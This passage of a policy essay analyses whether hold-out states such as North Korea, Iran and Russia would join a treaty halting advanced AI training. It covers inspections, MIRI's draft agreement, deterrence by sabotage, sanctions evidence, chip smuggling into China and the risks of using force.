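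Iran is the most recent case and probably the most damaging to American credibility. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, put two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage and admitted inspectors, who repeatedly found that it was keeping to the limits. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later.

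The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In June a memorandum ended the war and gave the two sides 60 days to reach agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). They have still not agreed on either, and Iran still has nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance proposed direct talks in a letter, that Iran's foreign minister saw no need to meet the Americans "at this stage", and that Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal.

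North Korean officials have drawn the same lesson from such cases for fifteen years. In March 2011, the foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (PRI, 2011). It said the Americans had sugar-coated the tactic with talk of security and better relations (The Japan Times, *Sanctions won't stop Pyongyang*, 2016). After a nuclear test in 2013, the state news agency pointed to the "tragic consequences" for countries that "abandoned halfway their nuclear programs" (Transcend, *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*). In March 2026, Kim Jong Un told his parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" his country was right to resist American "sweet talk" (Ada Derana, *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Korea's decision*, 2026). In the same speech, he ruled out trading his weapons for sanctions relief or security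 guarantees, according to Newser's summary (*North Korea's Kim*, 2026).

### Whether the lesson is overdrawn

North Korea wanted nuclear weapons long before Gaddafi's death or the Iran war. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American officials urged North Korea to treat Gaddafi's deal as a model, but it refused and tested a bomb in 2006. Gaddafi was still in power then and his international standing had improved, so his death cannot have been the reason. Lim Jae-cheon of Korea University told the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) that the Iran war may speed up North Korea's programme but is unlikely to be a new factor in it, because the country has pursued nuclear weapons for so long.

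The cases are also less clear than North Korean officials claim. Gaddafi had no bomb to give up, and some of his centrifuges were still in their crates. NATO intervened because he was killing Libyans who had risen against him. Nuclear weapons would not have prevented the uprising, though they would probably have kept NATO away. Ukraine never had full control of its warheads, since the launch codes were in Moscow. *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), by the historian Mariana Budjeryn, describes the isolation and expense Ukraine would have faced had it tried to keep them.

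A government could draw at least two lessons from Iran's experience. Iran honoured a deal and the United States broke it, which is a reason not to sign. But Iran's enemies attacked when it had neither kept to the limits nor built a bomb, so the danger may lie in doing neither. Bennett (2026) notes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that Iran's governmental structure survived the war, even though the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and many senior figures died. That would be little comfort to a ruler who cares mainly about his own survival, since the dead included the supreme leader.

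A lesson can affect policy even if it is exaggerated. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone left in the North Korean elite who favoured giving up nuclear weapons would now keep quiet. NPR's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reports that some experts think the attacks on Iran raised Kim's threshold for reviving talks with Washington. An adviser in Pyongyang who wanted to recommend an AI treaty would first have to explain why the American promise in it was different from earlier ones.

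One good argument for North Korea to join an AI moratorium is that it could keep its nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un refuses to trade away a deterrent he already has, but the treaty would only require him to forgo an AI that he has no realistic prospect of building and that, by assumption, he believes would kill him. If the United States later broke its promises, he would still have his missiles. Russia and China would also keep their nuclear weapons, though they would have much more AI to give up. The risk of broken promises matters most for countries like Iran, which has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

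### A halt that keeps the leaders ahead

A ruler may trust the leading powers to keep an agreement and still object to its terms. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would stop large new training runs but allow the use of existing AI. A country that has never trained a leading model would have to promise not to, while American companies could keep the models they already have. The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and they would decide which other states could join the Council.

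American critics would make the opposite complaint. Scher and colleagues list ceding the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both complaints can be fair, because the halt would preserve the current American lead but stop Americans from widening it as they hope to. A country that is behind would therefore gain from the halt if it expected to fall further behind, but lose if it expected to catch up, as many Chinese officials presumably do.

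The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It allows nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested them before 1967, and everyone else has to renounce them and accept inspections. In return, the other states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India refused to sign, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". About 190 states joined anyway. Many resent how little the five have disarmed, but most never wanted a bomb and were glad of some assurance that their neighbours would not get one. The inequality mattered most to the few countries that did want one, and an AI treaty would most need countries like these to join.

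During negotiations over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Japan worried that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants while American and Soviet plants stayed closed. In December 1967, President Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear facilities to the same inspectors, except those with direct national security significance. The offer was mostly symbolic, since everyone already knew the United States had nuclear weapons, but it helped. The MIRI plan is fairer than the treaty in this respect, because inspectors would routinely enter American and Chinese data centres and would spend most of their time there, since those countries have most of the chips.

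States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which could give a poor country more AI than it has now. North Korea and Russia evidently care about such benefits, since they asked for technology transfer in the resolution they brought to the UN in November 2026.

States have compensated one another before. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, a country that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals comparable gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. Weak states may view this practice less favorably, because the compensation could come at their expense. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland.

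Compensation also has a commitment problem, because the giver can stop giving. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He also mentions a much stranger reassurance: the United States could leave its AI infrastructure open to attack so that rivals could punish it for breaking its word. He doesn't think this would be easy, given how many data centres there are and how many private companies own them.

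A more practical choice is where to put the chips. If a joining state only rents computing power from abroad, its supplier can cut it off within hours. If the chips sit in a monitored data centre on its own soil, it can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Iran had a similar safeguard under the 2015 deal, which let it store its spare centrifuges at home, and it could rebuild its programme after the Americans left. But whatever protects a state against betrayal also helps it to cheat. Kim could safely sign only a treaty that he could quickly leave, and the other members would worry about him leaving as much as he worries about them betraying him.

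### What inspectors would see

Verification should appeal to a ruler who is afraid of superintelligence. He wants to know that nobody in California or Shenzhen is building one, and he can find out only through inspections or very good spies. But he would have to let inspectors into his own country too.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that most failures to limit arms occur because inspections for weapons also reveal other secrets. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and another can inspect it and respond by attacking or building up its own arms. For a deal to work, inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own government would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the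 weapon, because the inspected state could show everything. Fear of cheating is therefore not enough to prevent an agreement.

An invented example shows how the two conditions collide. Suppose that a ruler who is caught cheating loses 10.

| Where inspectors may go | Chance that they find a secret project | Largest prize for which cheating does not pay | What else they may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
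| Civilian data centres | 50% | 10 | Commercial secrets |
| Military bases as well | 70% | 23 | Weak points in the country's defences |
| Palaces and security headquarters as well | 90% | 90 | Where the ruler sleeps and who guards him |

Controlled superintelligence would be enormously valuable, so other governments would want the access in the bottom row. A ruler who is sure that superintelligence would kill him expects to gain nothing from it, and other governments could safely accept hardly any inspections if they knew he believed this. They can't know what he believes, so they will still ask to inspect the palaces.

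Saddam Hussein faced almost exactly this demand. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors at sites connected with Saddam's safety. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons, also guarded him. He had good reason to be suspicious. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he had something to hide.

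Open societies also worry about what inspectors might find. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how weak those forces were. The great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections because battleships take years to build and are easy to see in a dockyard. In the 1980s American officials demanded the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept the same rule at home.

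*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies to see which ones states could limit. It compared how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widespread, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. Drones and cyber weapons are widespread and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, which puts them in what the paper calls a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone, and they consider a nuclear-style inspectorate for AI fundamentally flawed.

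Their argument is weaker against a moratorium than against most other kinds of AI treaty. An inspector enforcing a limit on military AI has to work out what a system is for. The MIRI plan bans all training above its limit, whether the result would pilot a drone or diagnose cancer, so the inspector mainly has to know how many chips there are and how heavily they are used. But the chips are still spread through banks, ministries and armies. The plan allows only 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, or two servers' worth, and searching a country full of bunkers for one more server would be extremely intrusive. A police state might object even more to the interviews with researchers.

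Technology could ease the conflict between transparency and security, as it did for the missile treaty of 1987. American negotiators dropped their demand for access everywhere and proposed to monitor one Soviet production plant with a sensor. It could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Scher and colleagues hope for similar tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would allow fewer inspections. A closed state may distrust these devices too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied putting any in them.

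Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would also help, if both sides trusted it. Iran no longer trusts the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 2025 it told the agency about a new enrichment site at Isfahan, and according to the Arms Control Association, inspectors were due to visit on the day that Israel attacked. Nothing suggests that the notification caused the attack, but an Iranian general could understandably wonder whether it did. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In June 2026 the agency's head said that they would go in, but Tehran answered that this would happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By November the agency was asking about regular traffic near the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium, and such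 traffic looks more suspicious when inspectors can see less.

North Korea might be easier to deal with than Iran or Russia. It makes no advanced chips, so other countries could limit its AI mostly by monitoring chip sales and smuggling. They would need far less access to Kim's palaces than the table suggests, at least while training a dangerous system takes thousands of chips.

### Abstaining without signing

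A ruler who fears superintelligence does not need to join a treaty to refrain from building it. By staying out, he avoids inspections, owes nothing to Washington or Beijing, and can change his mind. He is perhaps the most likely kind of holdout that a scientific consensus might produce.

Voluntary restraint has worked reasonably well for nuclear tests. The United States signed the 1996 treaty banning them but never ratified it, yet went more than thirty years without a nuclear explosion. India and Pakistan refused to sign, but neither tested for more than 25 years after their 1998 tests. Seismometers made this possible because they can detect an underground explosion from another continent, so each country could check that the others weren't testing.

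Unlike an underground nuclear test, an AI training run does not shake the ground, and a country's rivals cannot see that its ruler has decided to use his data centres only for weather forecasts. Saddam Hussein had stopped pursuing weapons of mass destruction, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that he was still pursuing them. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies based this almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was known to be skilled at concealment, the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded the following year. With AI, rivals who could not verify a state's restraint might well resume the race rather than invade, which is the outcome that a ruler frightened of AI most wants to avoid.

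Whether abstention is enough therefore depends mainly on how many chips a state has. North Korea's abstention would be enough for several years, because other countries can see that it lacks the means. Unverified abstention by China, Russia or the United States would be much better than a race but could not hold a moratorium together for long. States in between might refuse to sign but still let chip sellers track their hardware or invite a neutral inspector to their largest data centres. A coalition should probably welcome such an arrangement, even if it looks untidy.

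The ruler would also have to stop everyone else in his country from training dangerous AI. His companies might want the profits, and his generals or his successor might not share his fears. To be confident that nobody was training it secretly, he would need to count the chips, monitor the data centres and question the researchers. He would then have built most of the monitoring system that foreign inspectors were asking to use.

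## What a coalition can do about states that stay out

Yudkowsky and Soares's fallback requires persuading far fewer governments than a universal treaty does, because only a handful of countries produce the hardware needed to train a superintelligence. If the great powers believe in the danger and act together, they can withhold chips from everyone else. Whether a hold-out accepts the science then matters less than whether it can get chips.

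### How MIRI would treat non-members

The MIRI Technical Governance Team explained in a post on the forum LessWrong how it expects this to work. Its plan has roughly six steps:

1. The United States and China halt their own development and bring in the countries that control the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.
2. Members move their chips into monitored data centres and stop selling chips and chip-making machines to outsiders. Inspectors also check that nobody outside is using the members' chips remotely.
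3. States that join get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, and rich members help poor ones with the cost of monitoring.
4. States that stay out face import bans on their AI services and limits on raw materials for chips. If they already own many chips, members add economic sanctions and visa bans.
5. Members forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moves abroad to continue it risks arrest, while one who stays can get funding for safer work.
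6. If a state still moves towards superintelligence, members sabotage the project with cyberattacks, then seize or disable its hardware.

Members would also have to watch outsiders that never build anything dangerous themselves. Such a state could host a laboratory that a member wants to hide, or hire researchers who lost their jobs because of the halt. The Team concedes that monitoring would be most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work.

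Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the last step can include air strikes. A member may take this step if it has credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or use the attack as a pretext for regime change, and it must announce what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

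The Executive Council reviews each attack, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a generous reading, because Article 51 concerns self-defence against armed attacks, and a training run is not an armed attack.

The cases of North Korea and Iran suggest that outside pressure can delay a determined government, but not that it can stop one. North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and Iran still has nuclear material after years of sabotage and two rounds of air strikes. This makes them odd choices for the Team to offer as good examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology.

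### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a rival proposal that does not need a treaty. It argues that the great powers can already deter one another by threatening to wreck any project that comes close to superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

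Their scheme does not require governments to agree about the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose that the United States is close to building superintelligence. China is in danger if the United States loses control of the system, but also if it keeps control, because China's rival then has an overwhelming weapon. So a Chinese leader who believes that superintelligence would be powerful has just as much reason to stop the project even if he thinks that runaway AI is science fiction.

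The threats would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on the rival's laboratories, then secretly tamper with training runs, openly attack cooling systems or power plants and, if all this failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think defending data centres is impractical, because missiles can reach anything above ground and building data centres underground would take three to five times as long.

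Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation, which responds to a visible attack. A state has to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, and nobody knows which training run will be the one that matters. It could act too late to stop the project, or so early that it starts a conflict over a harmless system. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders clear, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. Agreeing on these measures would require rivals to negotiate much of what a treaty would contain.

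They write that the standoff, which rests on threats of sabotage, works only among "rational actors", so they do not rely on it to restrain the states that sceptics of a moratorium usually have in mind. They write that the great powers should instead keep chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states". For North Korea, this is much the same as what MIRI recommends.

### What sanctions achieve

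The most widely used count of sanctions comes from the Peterson Institute, an economic research organisation in Washington. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) divided 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 into 204 cases by goal and phase, and judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of the cases.

| Type of case | Success rate |
|---|---|
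| All cases | 34% |
| Modest goals, such as freeing a prisoner | 51% |
| Major changes of policy | 30% |
| Targets that were already adversaries | 19% |
| Autocratic targets | 28% |
| Autocratic targets, major changes of policy | 9% |

The hold-outs that sceptics worry about are mostly autocratic adversaries, and the coalition would be demanding a major change from them. Even the 19 percent success rate against adversaries overstates what sanctions achieve on their own, because seven of the nine successes, including both world wars, also involved military force or the threat of it.

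Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the same study had claimed in 115 cases, and accepted five of them. By his count, force had settled 18 of the other 35, eight showed no evidence that the target had given way, six were not really economic sanctions and three were unclear.

The two counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Pape asked whether sanctions work without force. Hufbauer and colleagues gave each case up to four points for how far the target had changed and up to four for how much the sanctions had helped. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partial result was enough. Their method suits a coalition that plans to combine sanctions with other measures, but a partial result may be worth little if the target keeps its best laboratory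 running.

Pape also explains why rulers hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, governments find substitutes for what they can no longer buy, and unpopular rulers shift the hardship onto people whose support they don't need. Kim Jong Il shifted hardship in this way during the famine of the 1990s.

Sanctions can also fail when another state helps the target. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A coalition on AI would face the same problem if a large state outside it decided to trade with the other states that stayed out.

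These figures are weak evidence about chip controls, however, because they cover sanctions in Pape's sense, which hurt an economy to make its government change its mind. Pape distinguishes these from a *strategic embargo*, which denies an adversary particular goods to delay its military progress. A chip embargo can work without changing the government's mind, as long as it keeps the government from getting the chips.

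### How well chip controls hold

China has been the main target of American chip controls since 2022, but many chips have still reached it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

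Some of the evidence is public. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal before Washington tightened its rules this November. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA servers and rented many of them to Chinese firms. When NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. NVIDIA later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

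Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents in which the AI developer Moonshot rents banned servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. In most of the cases he lists, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had an obvious use for. A coalition that feared superintelligence would presumably check such orders more carefully than a seller trying to meet a sales target.

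An embargo has to be judged by what the target receives, and smuggling that supplies a third of a country's computing power is a large leak. NVIDIA calls the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, and it is small compared with world shipments. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom alone shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

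China's own chips are a bigger long-term problem, but their output is still small. Even under generous assumptions about Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, an estimate published by the Council on Foreign Relations put the total computing power of its chips at 5 percent of NVIDIA's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next training chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

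Some analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Both forecasts could be right, since Huawei can dominate its home market and still fall further behind NVIDIA. But China would not need to match NVIDIA to be a dangerous hold-out.

### What Russia, Iran and North Korea have

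There is little public data on the other hold-outs, but Russia has at least some modern hardware. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers that year, despite Western sanctions. Each server holds eight chips, so this route alone supplied nearly 9,000 chips.

North Korea has the money to buy AI chips. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy some 48,000 H100 chips at that year's prices. It would have had more trouble buying that many unnoticed, powering them and finding people who could use them. Iran has better engineers and easier smuggling routes, but it suffered serious electricity shortages even before this year's war.

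A few thousand chips are not enough to compete with the leading companies today. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If Russia's 9,000 chips were all H100s and ran at half their theoretical speed, a run of that size would take about three and a half years. But better algorithms keep reducing that time. The table compares the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite with a 1.5-fold yearly reduction, which a ban on algorithm research might achieve.

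| Years from now | Time needed if requirements fall threefold a year | Time needed if they fall by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 5 months | 19 months |
| 5 | 5 days | 6 months |
| 10 | 32 minutes | 3 weeks |

The table shows that an embargo on chips alone would only delay states that stay out. The last row is not a literal forecast, because few of the chips would still work and no trend is sure to last a decade. The models of 2025 were also not superintelligent.

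The threefold figure is disputed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the past gains came from a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, a state with few chips would see less than a threefold gain. Aaron Scher argued in a rough analysis that December, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, that the figure may be too low. After one year of progress at 60× per year, the Russian chips would need only about three weeks.

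Catching up can be much cheaper than leading because a developer that is behind can copy the leaders. One way is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation helped, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

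Distillation is less of a threat to a moratorium than it seems, because a hold-out can catch up by copying the coalition's models but can't get ahead that way once the coalition has stopped developing better ones. To go further, the hold-out would need its own research and a lot of computing power. The coalition would still have to stop at a level of capability that it could tolerate every hold-out reaching, and that level gets harder to find with each new generation of models.

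### Force against a nuclear-armed state

Scher and colleagues cite three main precedents for attacking a weapons programme, all against countries that had no nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010. The two countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it had obstructed weapons inspectors.

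North Korea has been harder to attack. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, the Clinton administration considered striking the country's reactor but negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had also tried a version of Stuxnet on North Korea and failed, because its agents could not reach the isolated machines that ran the nuclear programme. A secret AI project there would probably be just as isolated.

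Since then North Korea has acquired missiles that can probably reach American cities. If the coalition fired at a data centre near Pyongyang, Kim Jong Un would have minutes to decide whether the missiles were aimed at the data centre or at him, and whether to launch his own. He might well guess wrong. That risk would make the coalition hesitate, and Kim would know this.

Nuclear weapons do not always deter attacks. India and Pakistan bombed each other in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers the following month, but nobody responded with a nuclear weapon. It might be feasible to sabotage a data centre in Siberia, or even strike it, if the attacker made its limited purpose clear. But a ruler who thinks his data centre is months away from making him permanently safe may fight harder over it than Vladimir Putin did over the bombers.

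Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on how likely the coalition thinks superintelligence is to kill everyone. Suppose a hold-out's project has a 20 percent chance of success if nobody stops it, and bombing it carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. A government that thinks superintelligence is 95 percent likely to kill everyone sees a 19 percent risk of extinction and has a strong case for attacking. If it puts that likelihood at 10 percent, it sees only a 2 percent risk and should hold back unless it thinks nuclear war would be less than two-fifths as bad as extinction. It might still have another reason to attack, which is to keep a controlled superintelligence out of its enemy's hands.

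The hold-out state can make the same calculation, so the threat deters it only if it thinks the coalition is truly frightened. The coalition members' own halt would help to prove that they are.

### The dangers of enforcement

Intelligence agencies would have to find a few secret projects among many innocent data centres. For example, there might be 200 suspicious sites outside the coalition, two of which are hiding something. If analysts correctly flagged 90 percent of the dangerous sites and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the others, their list would have about 12 sites, about 10 of them harmless. The coalition would need inspectors to tell which were dangerous, but the countries hosting these sites would have refused inspections. Governments may also act on a confident but wrong assessment, as they did when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

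Threats may also convince hold-outs that the agreement is a weapon for powerful states, as Ali Khamenei suspected any such agreement would be. Under the MIRI draft, two nuclear powers would run the agreement, keep most of the world's chips and reserve the right to bomb anyone else's. The draft's clause forbidding regime change will probably not reassure an Iranian official who has lived through two rounds of air strikes.

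MIRI can fairly answer that the rules bind powerful states too. A coalition could also rely on the least frightening forms of pressure. Unlike a threat of attack, an embargo does not make a ruler fear for his life, so it gives him no new reason to take risks. It therefore makes sense to keep the threat of attack narrow and to put far more effort into customs inspections than into bombers.

A further worry is that enforcement would concentrate power in the governments that carry it out. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse. They write that if a company did build a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. The comparison is reasonable, but the risk of misuse by governments remains. A halt could last for decades, and by its end the American and Chinese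 governments might have grown used to controlling nearly every advanced chip. They would also have a large say in when the danger had passed.

Supporters of the fallback can answer many of these objections by lowering their aims. A coalition only has to keep North Korea several years behind a frontier that is no longer moving. It does not have to persuade Kim Jong Un, overthrow him or even get his signature, and it can tolerate some smuggling as long as the total stays small. This looks achievable for some years against a poor and isolated state. It is a much weaker answer to Russia, which has nuclear weapons, capable programmers, at least a few thousand good chips and a long border with China.

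### Who has to be convinced

Nearly every measure works far better if China is in the coalition. China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade and about a third of Russia's, so it could enforce sanctions that the United States cannot enforce alone. Most of the smuggled chips also go to China. If it joined, inspectors could count those chips, and the coalition's control of the supply chain would extend to Huawei's factories. An American strike on North Korea would also be less likely to start a wider war if China had agreed to it, since China and North Korea have had a defence treaty since 1961.

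If China stayed out, the coalition would face an autocratic adversary with a growing chip industry and a nuclear arsenal, and sanctions, embargoes or force would be unlikely to stop it. A coalition without the United States would be even worse off, because American companies design most of the chips and train many of the leading models.

Either country could also leave later. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce. They suggest the two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan.

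A smaller bargain would require less belief in AI risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted it to reach terrorists. For the same reason, Washington and Beijing could agree to track advanced chips and keep them from North Korea while continuing to compete with each other. This would deal with North Korea, the hold-out sceptics mention most often, but the United States and China, the two most dangerous hold-outs, would still be free to race.

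To get the full version, scientists would have to persuade only the American and Chinese governments instead of nearly two hundred, and both already have excellent scientists of their own. But those two would need much stronger persuasion. A small country with no AI industry can sign a moratorium because it is mildly worried, since it gives up almost nothing. The United States and China would have to halt their most valuable industry, open their data centres to each other, pay to police the rest of the world and perhaps risk a war with a nuclear-armed state. An estimated risk of 5 or 10 percent might not be enough to persuade them, and so far neither has offered even to slow down.
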